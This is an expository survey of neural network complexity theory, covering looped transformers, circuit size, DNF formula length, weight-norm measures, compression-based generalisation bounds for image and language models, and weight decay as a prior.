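The computation must also be exact. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with ordinary soft attention cannot compute every function if it rounds all its arithmetic to a fixed number of digits. For example, it cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. Its position encoding eventually repeats, and the attention weights on long inputs can become so small that they round to zero. Li and Wang avoid this with hard attention and a position encoding adjusted to the length of the window. In Musat's network, hard attention always has a unique maximum, and each cell only needs to find its neighbours or the tape head.

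Hard attention is an idealisation, but approximating it may not take much extra precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) simulates Turing machines with soft attention, and the number of bits needed for the attention weights grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time. Going from a million steps to a trillion raises that double logarithm from 4.3 to 5.3. Musat's result also applies only to networks that give the right output for every input. A network that is right on 99.9% of inputs computes a different function, whose complexity could be higher or lower.

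The minimum must also cover networks of every size. With a fixed layout and a fixed grid there are only finitely many networks, so they compute only finitely many functions and K(f) cannot tend to infinity. Training usually starts from one layout and ends with one set of weights, whose norm is an upper bound on the minimum and so still bounds the complexity from above. For example, a ternary looped transformer with 50,000 non-zero weights has a description of at most about 930,000 bits plus a constant, however its weights were found. But a large norm doesn't show that the function is complex.

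No program can compute the smallest possible norm either. Musat's May version gives the argument for the non-zero count. If a program could compute the minimum, it could also estimate K to within a logarithmic factor, which no program can do. As with K, one can approach the minimum from above by running all networks in order of size for longer and longer. Measuring a particular network is therefore easy, but finding the simplest network for a function is as hard in principle as finding the shortest program.

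Finally, the block must repeat. The simulator's weights carry out the same rules on every pass, so a program that runs for a trillion steps needs no more weights than one of the same length that stops after ten. A network without a loop applies each layer once, so it must have enough layers and neurons for the whole computation, and its size can depend on the program's running time as well as its length.

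## Networks without loops: circuit size and formula length

A network without loops needs enough neurons for the whole computation, so the closest standard measure of its complexity is circuit size. This is the smallest number of AND, OR and NOT gates that can compute a function when each gate runs only once, on the function's inputs or the outputs of earlier gates.

### Short programs that run for a long time

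Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, describe a program that tests whether a number n is prime. Two nested loops multiply every pair of whole numbers from 2 to n, and the program checks whether any product equals n. The program is a few lines long, however large n is. The paper proves that a feedforward ReLU network can reproduce any program in a small programming language for all inputs up to a limit N. But the network has no loops, so each multiplication needs its own neurons. There are about a million multiplications for N = 1,000 and about a trillion for N = 1,000,000.

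These neurons repeat the same few weights, so the network still has a short description. Chatterjee and Sudijono use a code that writes a repeated stretch of weights once, along with the number of repetitions. Their bound on the description length grows with the logarithm of N, so it only doubles when N goes from a thousand to a million. The weights therefore have a low Kolmogorov complexity K(θ), although the non-zero count and every L_p cost are very large.

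Faster tests for primes exist, so a much smaller network could do this job. But for some functions, every circuit is large even though a short program exists. Jacot (2026) notes in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, because each gate has one of three types and at most two inputs. For T = 30,000 this is about 2^940,000. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 binary inputs, one for each way to fill in a table of 2^20 answers, so most of them need more than 30,000 gates.

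A short program can find the alphabetically first of these tables that no circuit with 30,000 gates or fewer can produce. It tries every table and every circuit, which would take absurdly long. With 40 inputs, the same argument gives a function that needs more than 10 billion gates, and only a couple of numbers in the program change.

A small circuit guarantees a short program, because listing a circuit's T gates takes about T log₂(3T²) bits, and K(f) is at most this plus a constant. Circuit size can therefore be far larger than K(f) but not much smaller. For this reason, Jacot expects a preference for small circuits to work nearly as well as a preference for short programs, except on tasks whose running time is much longer than their description.

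Circuit size also has a practical advantage over K, because a program can compute it by trying every circuit. According to *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025), deciding whether a circuit with at most s gates produces a given table is in NP, meaning a computer can check a proposed circuit quickly. As of August 2025, nobody knew whether the problem was NP-complete, that is, as hard as any problem in NP. No known algorithm is much better than brute force.

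### Neurons as gates

If x and y are 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron that computes x + y − 1 is an AND gate, and one that computes 1 − x is a NOT gate, so every circuit translates into a network with a few weights per gate. Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023), in *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, also prove the reverse for networks with floating-point weights. They translate networks into Boolean programs, which are lists of rules such as "X becomes Y and not Z" that all apply at once in every round.

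For a fixed number format and fixed activation functions, a network with N neurons and L connections can be translated into a program of size proportional to N + L. A program of size s can be translated into a network whose neuron count is proportional to s, with at most two incoming connections per neuron. These results cover networks with loops, and Ahvonen and colleagues show that the same sizes hold for feedforward networks and feedforward programs. If connections may not skip layers, one of the two translations can square the size.

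At fixed precision, the number of neurons and connections in a feedforward network measures circuit size up to a constant factor. This factor can be large, because the bound grows with the fourth power of the number of digits in the number format. Even networks whose activation function is the identity, which would be linear in exact arithmetic, can simulate any Boolean program, because rounding makes them non-linear.

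This result is about counts, and converting a count to an L_p cost brings back the factor (M/δ)^p, which is astronomically large for floating-point weights. Jacot instead allows real-valued weights and a small error in the output.

### Circuit size at a given error

A circuit can read the binary digits of the inputs and write some binary digits of the answer, so it can only approximate real numbers in general. Jacot defines C(f, ε) as the number of gates in the smallest circuit whose root-mean-square error is at most ε over the distribution of inputs. The most important property is how fast C(f, ε) grows as ε shrinks. If C(f, ε) is at most c·ε^(−γ), halving ε multiplies this bound by 2^γ. For example, smooth functions of d variables with k derivatives have γ of about d/k in the worst case, so 12 variables and three derivatives give γ of about 4. Jacot uses the smallest possible value of c^(1/γ)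 as a measure of the function's size, written ‖f‖_{M^γ}.

Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples. Their error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. This corresponds to γ = 2, and functions with γ above 2 are in the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime.

The main discovery is that, in this regime, approximating an average can take fewer gates than approximating every function in it. Suppose f is the average of a thousand functions, each with circuits of size ε^(−4) for error ε, and we want an error of about 1/16. Computing all thousand functions to this accuracy takes 65,536 gates each, or about 66 million in total. Computing only 256 of them, chosen at random, takes about 17 million. Using crude circuits for most of the samples and accurate ones for only a few takes even fewer. The table leaves out constant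 factors.

| Error of circuit | Functions sampled | Gates for each | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 1/2 | 512 | 16 | 8,192 |
| 1/4 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

The first row gives a rough estimate of the average, and each later row estimates the correction from one accuracy to the next. The corrections shrink as the circuits improve, so averaging them takes fewer samples. The total is about 127,000 gates, less than twice the size of a single function's circuit. The total would be the same if f were the average of a million functions. At least one random choice of samples must do as well as the typical one, so a fixed circuit of this size exists.

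When γ is above 2, the last row dominates and the total stays proportional to ε^(−γ). When γ is below 2, the first row dominates and takes about ε^(−2) gates, more than a single function needs. Jacot proves that for every γ above 2 there is a constant c_γ such that the size of a sum of functions is at most c_γ times the sum of their sizes, however many functions there are. The set of functions of size at most 1 is therefore convex up to a constant factor, which grows without limit as γ approaches 2. By contrast, Ongie and Parhi proved that the functions deep fully connected ReLU networks can compute with a limited L_2 cost do not form a convex set.

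Jacot shows that, for sufficiently smooth functions, minimising circuit size is roughly equivalent to fitting the data with a weighted sum of circuits under an L_1 penalty. This second problem is convex, which usually makes minimisation easier, but the sum ranges over all possible circuits, and their number grows exponentially with size. A search might still be much faster than brute force if the true function is a sum of many small circuits, because it could find them one at a time. Jacot leaves the analysis of such an algorithm to later work.

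### Weights that count by their effect

The networks in Jacot's theorem are residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its output to a running list of numbers. The simpler of two measures of their weights is

R_lin(θ) = Σ |θ_i| × s_i,

where s_i is the root-mean-square change in the output per unit change in weight i. This is an L_1 norm in which each weight counts in proportion to its effect on the output. A weight of 4 with a sensitivity of 0.01 adds 0.04, and a weight of 0.1 with a sensitivity of 1 adds 0.1. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the sum unchanged, because it halves or doubles the sensitivities to match.

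The measure limits how many weights a network needs. Multiplying each weight θ_i by P_i/λ_i, where P_i is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ_i, leaves its average value at θ_i. If λ_i is small, P_i is usually zero, which removes the weight, but when P_i is not zero the weight becomes much larger. If the changes are small enough to ignore interactions between weights, the expected squared error of the output is the sum of θ_i²s_i²/λ_i. The expected number of remaining weights is at most the sum of the λ_i.

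For a squared error of ε², the best choice is λ_i = |θ_i|s_i × R_lin/ε². The λ_i then add up to R_lin²/ε², so about that many weights are enough. For example, suppose a network has a million weights, each of which adds 0.00001 to R_lin, so R_lin is 10. With ε = 0.1, every λ_i is 0.01, so about 10,000 weights remain, each a hundred times its original size. For a given R_lin and ε, this estimate does not depend on the number of weights in the original network.

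A plain L_2 penalty gives no such limit. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of a million independent inputs, each 1 or −1 at random, and every weight is 0.001. The L_2 penalty is 1, the same as for a single weight of 1. Yet any circuit with a root-mean-square error below 0.5 must read at least 750,000 of the inputs. R_lin is 1,000 for the million weights and 1 for the single weight. Since ordinary weight decay penalises squares, Jacot's theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

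Removing many weights at once changes the signals that the remaining weights receive, so the calculation above is only a first approximation. For the rigorous proof, Jacot uses a second measure, R(θ), which replaces average effects with worst-case ones. For every path through a neuron in a block, it multiplies the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights by the largest signal that can enter and by an upper bound on how much later layers can amplify the result. It adds these products within each block, raises each block's total to the power 2/3, adds the results and raises the sum to the power 3/2. A hundred blocks with a total of 1 each therefore give 1,000, compared with 100 if the totals were simply added. R_lin(θ) is at most 2R(θ).

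By the theorem, for every γ above 2, the function of any such network has size at most a constant times R(θ). The required circuit has about R²/ε² gates, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The network's depth and width don't appear in the bound.

### From circuits to networks and back

The other half of the result turns circuits into networks. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, AND returns the smaller of its two inputs, OR returns the larger, and NOT changes the sign. A few ReLU neurons can compute each of these. Taking the larger or smaller of two numbers never amplifies a change in them, so the sensitivities remain small and each gate adds roughly a constant to the measure.

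Jacot then builds a real-valued function from a series of corrections, each half as large as the one before. Suppose the function's circuit size grows as ε^(−ω). A correction of size ε then needs about ε^(−ω) gates, but because its output is multiplied by ε, it adds only about ε^(1−ω) to R. So if ω is above 1 and the function is smooth enough, ResNets with R of about ε^(1−ω) can approximate it. Conversely, if such ResNets exist, the function has circuits of size about ε^(−2ω). These two results form a "sandwich bound", in which circuit size limits R from both sides.

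Because the exponent doubles from ω to 2ω, converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. With ω = 3 and ε = 0.01, for example, the circuit has a million gates and the network has an R of about 10,000. Pruning the network guarantees only that R²/ε², or a trillion, gates are enough. This happens because R is the same for a million weights that each add 0.01 and for a trillion weights that each add 0.00000001. Minimising R may therefore give a circuit with as many gates as the square of the smallest possible number.

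Jacot suspects that the gap is this wide only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. If the function is a chain of smooth steps, each with its own number of inputs d and number of derivatives k, the exponent is the largest value of (d + 3)/k among them, compared with an optimum of d/k. For a step with 20 inputs and five derivatives, the exponent is 4.6 and the optimum is 4, whereas the general bound would give 8.

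The smoothness condition excludes some functions that small circuits can compute. For example, a circuit can compute the function that is 0 for inputs below 1/2 and 1 for the rest by copying the first binary digit of the input. A ReLU network is continuous, so its worst-case error near the jump is at least 1/2. R therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness. The two halves of the bound also measure error differently, one by the average over inputs and the other by the worst case, and the upper half counts a deep circuit as larger than a shallow one with the same number of gates. Jacot thinks these last two differences are probably artefacts of the proof.

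There are relatively few small circuits, so the error on new data can also be bounded for a small circuit that fits the training data. With N training examples and T gates, its squared error on new cases is at most about T log T/N. A larger circuit can get closer to the true function, but its bound is weaker. The circuit size that best balances these effects gives a squared error of about N^(−2/(2+γ)), up to logarithmic factors, for functions that fit the training data. With γ = 4, reducing the error tenfold requires a thousand times as many examples. For a ResNet that fits the data, the pruning theorem gives a bound of roughly R × B/√N, where B is the largest possible output. This bound depends on the depth and number of weights only through R, but Jacot acknowledges that bounds of this type tend to be very loose in practice.

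Jacot also uses the formula in reverse, to estimate γ from measured test error. In experiments on language models, test error fell as N^(−0.095), which corresponds to a γ of about 19 (the paper gives 18). That is far inside the convex regime, and halving the error would take about 500,000 times as many gates. The estimate is rough because the formula is for squared error and language models usually train on a different measure.

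### Two layers and an OR of ANDs

For one very restricted kind of network, the minimum weight norm exactly equals a complexity measure. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with discrete weights and binary inputs, which correspond to formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), an OR of several ANDs. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the full account.

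Each hidden neuron represents one AND, which the thesis calls a clause. A weight of 1 means the input must be on, −1 means it must be off, and 0 means it doesn't matter. The neuron's bias is 1 minus the number of its weights equal to 1, so the neuron outputs 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds up the clauses and outputs yes if any is true. An additional sign can reverse all the outputs.

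With three binary inputs, the rule that exactly one of the first two is on holds for four of the eight possible combinations. Writing one clause for each of the four takes four neurons with three non-zero weights each, or 12 in total. But the third input is irrelevant, so two clauses are enough, namely "the first is on and the second is off" and the reverse. Their weights are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and both biases are 0.

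| First input | Second input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The length of a formula is the number of conditions in it, which is 4 here. Mingard defines the DNF complexity of a function as the length of its shortest formula and proves that it equals the smallest possible number of non-zero weights in the first layer. Because the weights are ternary, it also equals the smallest sum of |w|^p for every p. Both measures exclude the biases and the second layer. Finding the shortest formula is NP-hard.

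Formula length can be much larger than circuit size. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of bits are on, needs k × 2^(k−1) conditions for k bits, or 448 for seven bits. The count is this high partly because the biases are fixed. If we allow any bias and second-layer weight, seven hidden neurons can compute the same function with 49 first-layer weights of 1. Each neuron receives the sum of the bits, and their outputs combine into a zigzag that is 1 at odd sums and 0 at even ones.

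Mingard first examined random networks with four inputs, which have 65,536 possible functions. A hundred million random draws of the weights produced all but 631 of them. Functions with short formulas came up far more often, but formula length didn't fully determine the frequency, since parity functions were rarer than other functions with formulas of equal length.

The training experiments used seven binary inputs, which give 128 possible cases. The networks were trained on 16 to 96 of these and tested on the rest. The targets included the parity of the first k bits. Gradient descent doesn't work directly on discrete weights, so Mingard used a random search that accepts or rejects each weight change based on the error and, optionally, a penalty on non-zero weights in both layers.

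Without the penalty, the networks eventually learned parity for up to four bits, but with six or seven bits they never did better than chance. The penalty improved test accuracy for up to four bits, and for one bit it gave perfect accuracy after 64 examples. One network with perfect test accuracy on four-bit parity had found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses and 32 conditions. The results for up to four bits were close to those of an exhaustive search for the shortest formula that fits the examples. A greedy method that changes one weight at a time, as a rough imitation of gradient descent, gave similar learning curves.

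On seven-bit parity, test accuracy fell with more examples, probably because shortening the formula adds mistakes. Dropping a condition from a clause shortens the formula but extends the clause to an input that differs from a training example in one bit, and under parity that input always has the opposite answer. Weight decay therefore helps when the true function has a short formula, but it can hurt when the function is simple but has no short formula. Mingard notes that the search becomes impractical for many more inputs and doesn't reproduce everything that ordinary training does.

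### Comparison with looped networks

Musat's equivalence theorem covers looped networks. For networks that cannot run every program, Musat cites these three lines of work. Musat describes Jacot's result as an equivalence between circuit size and weight norm, but it is much looser than the equivalence for looped networks and uses a nonstandard norm.

| Result | Network | Weights | Measure of the weights | Complexity | How closely they match |
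|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musat | Looped transformer with unlimited memory | Multiples of δ, up to M | L_p cost | K(f) / log₂ K(f) | Ratio to δ^p times this tends to 1 |
| Jacot | ResNet of any size | Real numbers | L_1 norm weighted by effect on the output | Circuit size at error ε, plus smoothness | Circuit size up to a square |
| Mingard | Two layers, binary inputs | −1, 0 or 1 | Non-zero first-layer weights | Length of the shortest DNF formula | Exact |
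| Ahvonen and colleagues | Any layout, with or without loops | Fixed floating-point format | Number of neurons and connections | Size of a Boolean program | Up to a constant factor |

The size needed to compute the parity of 20 bits depends heavily on the kind of network. A looped network can keep a running total, so the same weights work for inputs of any length. A circuit can combine the bits one after another, using four gates for each bit after the first, or 76 gates in total. The shortest DNF formula has about 10.5 million conditions.

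## What a short description guarantees about unseen data

If a network has a short description and fits its training examples, it will probably do almost as well on new examples from the same source. This guarantee, often called the Occam bound, has a proof of only a few lines and holds for networks with or without loops, whatever training method produced them.

### One network, then all of them

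Suppose each of a network's answers is either right or wrong. Its training error is the share of wrong answers on n independent examples, and its test error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new one. If we choose the network before seeing the examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that its training error is more than t below its test error is at most e^(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples and t = 0.05, this bound is e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

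Training chooses the network after seeing the examples, which makes a good fit by chance more likely. If 1,000 networks guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one gets them all right is about 62%. To account for this, we allow for every network at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so we can fix a total failure probability q and divide it among the networks. A network with an L-bit description gets the share q × 2^(−L). In a prefix-free code the numbers 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most q.

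Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the network's share and solving for t gives

t = √((L ln 2 + ln(1/q)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − q, every network in the code simultaneously has a test error of at most its training error plus its own t. The bound therefore holds for whichever network training picks.

For long descriptions, t is about 0.59 × √(L/n). Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points takes about 35 examples per bit of description, and halving the gap takes four times as many. The failure probability has little effect, because raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% is equivalent to adding fewer than six bits to the description.

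### The code has to come first

Any prefix-free code gives a valid bound if we fix it before seeing the examples. If we could choose the code afterwards, we could give the earlier network, which memorised random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten classes, the one-bit description 0. The formula would then limit its test error to about 0.6%, although its true test error is 90%. With a code fixed in advance, its description typically takes the full 166,000 bits, and t comes to 107 percentage points. The bound is then *vacuous*, meaning that it rules out no possible test error.

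A badly chosen code makes the description longer and the bound weaker, but the bound still holds. We can even choose the best of eight codes after training if we add three bits to the description to record the choice. Kolmogorov complexity, K, extends this idea to all computable codes, since it exceeds the description length under any one of them by at most a constant. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses the universal prior in this way. It replaces K with the size of a compressed file plus a small term for marking the file's end, because the bound needs only an upper limit on K.

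### Bounds from the weight norm

Musat applies the argument to looped networks whose weights are multiples of δ. The sparse-list code describes N non-zero weights in N log₂ N + O(N) bits, and N is at most δ^(−p)‖θ‖_p^p. With probability 1 − q, every such network that halts on all inputs therefore has a gap between test and training error below

√((δ^(−p)‖θ‖_p^p log₂‖θ‖_p^p + C‖θ‖_p^p + ln(1/q)) / n),

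where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the network. The number of neurons and the number of zero weights don't appear. Musat's version leaves out the factor of about 0.59, which makes little difference beside the unspecified C.

For networks that fit every training example, the bound shrinks faster as n grows. If a network's test error is above t, the probability that it gets all n examples right is less than (1 − t)^n, which is at most e^(−nt). For instance, a network with a test error of 10% has about a 0.003% chance of getting 100 examples right. Dividing up the failure probability as before gives a test error of at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/q))/n, with no square root. In Musat's version, the bound becomes the expression under the square root above.

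In a ternary network with 10,000 non-zero weights, the addresses take about 133,000 bits, and the counts and signs add up to 30,000 more. The table uses the total of 163,000 bits, a failure probability of 5% and the sharper constants from the derivation. The total excludes the fixed program that decodes and runs the network.

| Training examples | Largest gap, any training error | Largest test error, exact fit |
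|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 97 points | Vacuous |
| 250,000 | 48 points | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 24 points | 11% |
| 10,000,000 | 7.5 points | 1.1% |

On a yes-or-no task, where guessing is right half the time, the bound for a network with 10,000 weights becomes informative only with a few hundred thousand examples, or tens of examples per weight.

A network with a billion non-zero ternary weights has a description of about 33 billion bits. Guaranteeing a gap below 50 points would take about 46 billion independent examples, and a gap below 10 would take more than a trillion. Much of the description consists of the weights' addresses, which a network with every possible connection doesn't need. Its description is a billion one-bit signs, and 35 billion examples are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points.

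On a finer grid, the norm gives a much weaker bound than the number of non-zero weights does. For example, if 10,000 non-zero weights are multiples of 1/128 and have a typical size of 0.1, their squares add up to 100. This squared L_2 norm guarantees only that the network has at most 1.6 million non-zero weights. The corresponding description is about 34 million bits, whereas listing the actual weights with their values takes about 230,000. For a particular network, counting the non-zero weights gives a more useful bound, and compressing them is better still.

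### Compressing image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used standard engineering tools to compress a network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The compressed network took up 358 kilobytes, and the resulting bound on its error rate was 96.5%. Guessing gives an error rate of 99.9%, so the bound was informative but, as the paper acknowledges, far from tight. The paper estimates that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would need to fit into about 30 kilobytes for a sharp bound. This is consistent with the simple formula, which at 30 kilobytes gives a gap of about 26 points and a bound of 36%.

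Lotfi and colleagues got much closer by changing how they train. They write the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers, and they train only w. The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so only w needs describing. They also round the numbers in w to a few values, adjust these values during training, and give the most common ones the shortest codewords.

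For MNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, the compressed network takes 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. A sparse list of that length could hold only about 270 ternary weights. The simple formula gives a gap of about 13 points, and Lotfi and colleagues used a somewhat tighter inequality to guarantee an error of at most 11.6%. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, the guaranteed maximum error is 58.2%, compared with 90% for guessing, and for ImageNet it is 93.5%.

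Using some data to choose the code can lower the bound. Lotfi and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet and described only the changes needed for CIFAR-10, which brought the bound down to 35.1%. The code is still fixed before any CIFAR-10 pictures are used. They also split CIFAR-10 itself, choosing the starting point with one part and computing the bound on the rest, which gave 16.6%. But they argue that the 16.6% figure explains little. Almost all the learning happens on the first part, which the bound doesn't cover, and testing the starting network on the remaining pictures gives about as good a guarantee.

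### Language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their error is usually measured as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) impose a limit by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. If that share is 1% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the loss cannot exceed about 22 bits.

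The other difficulty is that neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The 2023 paper treated each document as one example, which leaves far fewer examples than tokens and so requires extreme compression. It combined the random subspace with a method that makes the change to each weight matrix a product of two thin matrices. The resulting bound for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This was the first informative bound for a language model, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text and had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2.

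In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on those before it, so every token counts as an example. With up to 1.2 trillion tokens, they did not need a subspace. Rounding each weight of a finished model to about two bits compressed it enough to give a meaningful bound.

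| Model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |

Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is wrong. The largest of the three LLaMA models has the worst bound because its description is ten times as long as the smallest one's. At two bits per weight, the simple formula gives a gap of about 6 points for LLaMA2-7B and 20 points for LLaMA2-70B.

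These figures have a narrower meaning than the ones for pictures. The bound limits the average loss when the passages in the data stay the same and only the token after each one is redrawn, so it doesn't cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the next token is often hard to predict even when the passage is familiar, so a model cannot do well by memorising. Across the GPT-2 models, an estimate of the quantity in the bound also had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

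Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the inequality so that its largest term grows with the number of bits per token instead of the square root of that number. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. At three bits per weight, the description comes to 0.15 bits per token. In their worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the total gap is at most 1.8 nats (2.6 bits), while guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats.

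If the number of bits per weight stays the same, this ratio does not change with model size, so a description of the weights cannot show the gap going to zero as models and data sets grow together. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training instead. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student. At each step, the student generates a series of candidate batches of text from a shared stream of pseudorandom numbers. A stronger network, the teacher, accepts one of them, and the sender transmits only its position in the series. Both copies of the student then train on that batch. When the student's predictions are close to the teacher's, the teacher usually accepts an early candidate, whose position takes few bits. The receiver can reconstruct the trained student without the teacher or the real data.

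Qiu and colleagues measured description lengths of around one bit per weight at 20 training tokens per weight, and the length per weight fell as the models grew. For a fixed loss, larger models had shorter descriptions in total. The resulting bounds were better than rounding every weight to four bits would give, even if rounding did not reduce quality. For a model with 247 million weights that reads text one character at a time, the guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats per character, compared with a loss of about 4.6 for guessing. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. After that, the description grew faster than the training loss fell, so the bound correctly predicts overfitting.

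Sending the message would take time that grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without producing it, which is enough for the Occam bound. The bound applies to the student, which learns from the teacher's selections, and not to a network trained in the ordinary way.

Other recent work changes what the description contains. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) lists which P features a language model uses out of a fixed pool of m. This list takes at most P ln(em/P) nats, which is again the length of the addresses in a sparse list. For 1,000 features out of a million, it is about 11,400 bits. The bound also includes the error from replacing the model with those features. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the compression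 approach to models that learn from automatically checked answers, where the data change as the model changes.

### What a norm leaves out

A weight norm doesn't reflect why any of these descriptions is short. In the subspace method, nearly all the weights are non-zero because θ₀ is random. A sparse list of a million such weights would take over 20 million bits, but a seed and 1,000 two-bit coordinates take little more than 2,000. The norm measures how far the weights are from zero, whereas the code length is the number of bits needed to specify them from a starting point that the receiver can reproduce.

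Rounding, like Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights, saves bits on digits that hardly affect the predictions, but removing those digits barely changes the norm. The length of the training-based code depends even less on the norm, since two networks with the same norm can differ greatly in how much the student had to learn to reach them.

The norm can also change when the network's performance doesn't. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a standard image network on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. With one common optimiser, the path norm for small training sets was around 100,000. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate lowered it to about 0.1, and reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised it to 100,000 or more. The test error was about the same in all three cases,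 so a bound based directly on such a norm would vary by a factor of a million between networks that perform about equally well.

None of this contradicts Musat's theorem, which concerns the smallest norm among all networks that compute a function, not the norm of the network that training produces.

### Does the bound explain anything?

A bound of this kind guarantees that a compressible network generalises, but it doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can show from the training curve that a model contains little information, but not why the curve has that shape. Zhang and Louis go further and argue that even a tight bound can fail to capture what makes networks generalise. One well-regarded measure from the same family gives nearly identical values for MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, although the networks make far more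 mistakes on CIFAR-10. They consider the 2022 compression bounds fragile too, in both the part that measures fit and the part that measures complexity.

The best reply comes from experiments in which Lotfi and colleagues damaged the data. With shuffled labels, the networks had no short description at any subspace size, and every error bound was 100%. With shuffled pixels, convolutional networks, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, lost their advantage over plain ones in both description length and generalisation. Descriptions therefore get longer when the data lose their structure. The same paper also tested the popular idea that the randomness of small training batches helps training find short descriptions. The error bounds for MNIST were 11.55% with small batches and 11.20% when every step used the whole training set, so batch noise isn't necessary for finding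 short descriptions.

The Occam bound still shows only that a short description is sufficient for good generalisation, not that it is necessary. A function that is right except on a random 1% of a huge set of inputs generalises very well but has no short description. Explaining which networks training prefers needs a separate argument. Weight decay is an obvious candidate for the cause of that preference, but Musat's guarantees apply only to a network that has already been found, and the paper proves nothing about whether training reaches the networks with the smallest norms.

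## Whether weight decay acts as a universal prior

Training with weight decay minimises the training loss plus a penalty on the weights. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the data, then by Bayes' rule the penalty is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of a prior probability. A penalty on squared weights gives a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Weight decay therefore favours some functions over others before any data arrive. This preference may or may not resemble the universal prior, in which each extra bit of program length halves a function's prior probability.

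The most probable function under a prior can hold only a small share of the total probability. Suppose one function has a probability of 1% and a million others share the remaining 99% equally. The first is about 10,000 times as probable as any other, but 99% of random draws produce a different one. Training is a search for a single good network, so the peak of the prior, its most probable function, matters most. Bayesian prediction averages over all the functions that fit the data, so the bulk of the probability matters more. Musat proves that weight decay can nearly match the universal prior at the peak, but has only negative results about the bulk.

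### The best single network

Given a training set S, the most probable function under the universal prior is the computable function f that minimizes K(f) − log₂ P(S | f), the length of a two-part description of S. Weight decay replaces K(f) with λ times the minimum weight norm of f. By Musat's equivalence theorem, this norm is about δ^p K(f)/log₂ K(f). Because log₂ K(f) varies between functions, no single λ makes the penalty equal to K(f) for all of them.

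Musat sets λ close to δ^(−p) log₂ B. The penalty is then about K(f) × log₂ B / log₂ K(f), which equals K(f) for functions of complexity B and exceeds K(f) for simpler ones. The table shows the penalty when B is a billion bits, taking the theorem's limiting formula as exact.

| K(f) in bits | Penalty in bits | Difference as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% |
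| 100 million | 112.5 million | 1.25% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |
| 2 billion | 1.935 billion | 6.5% |

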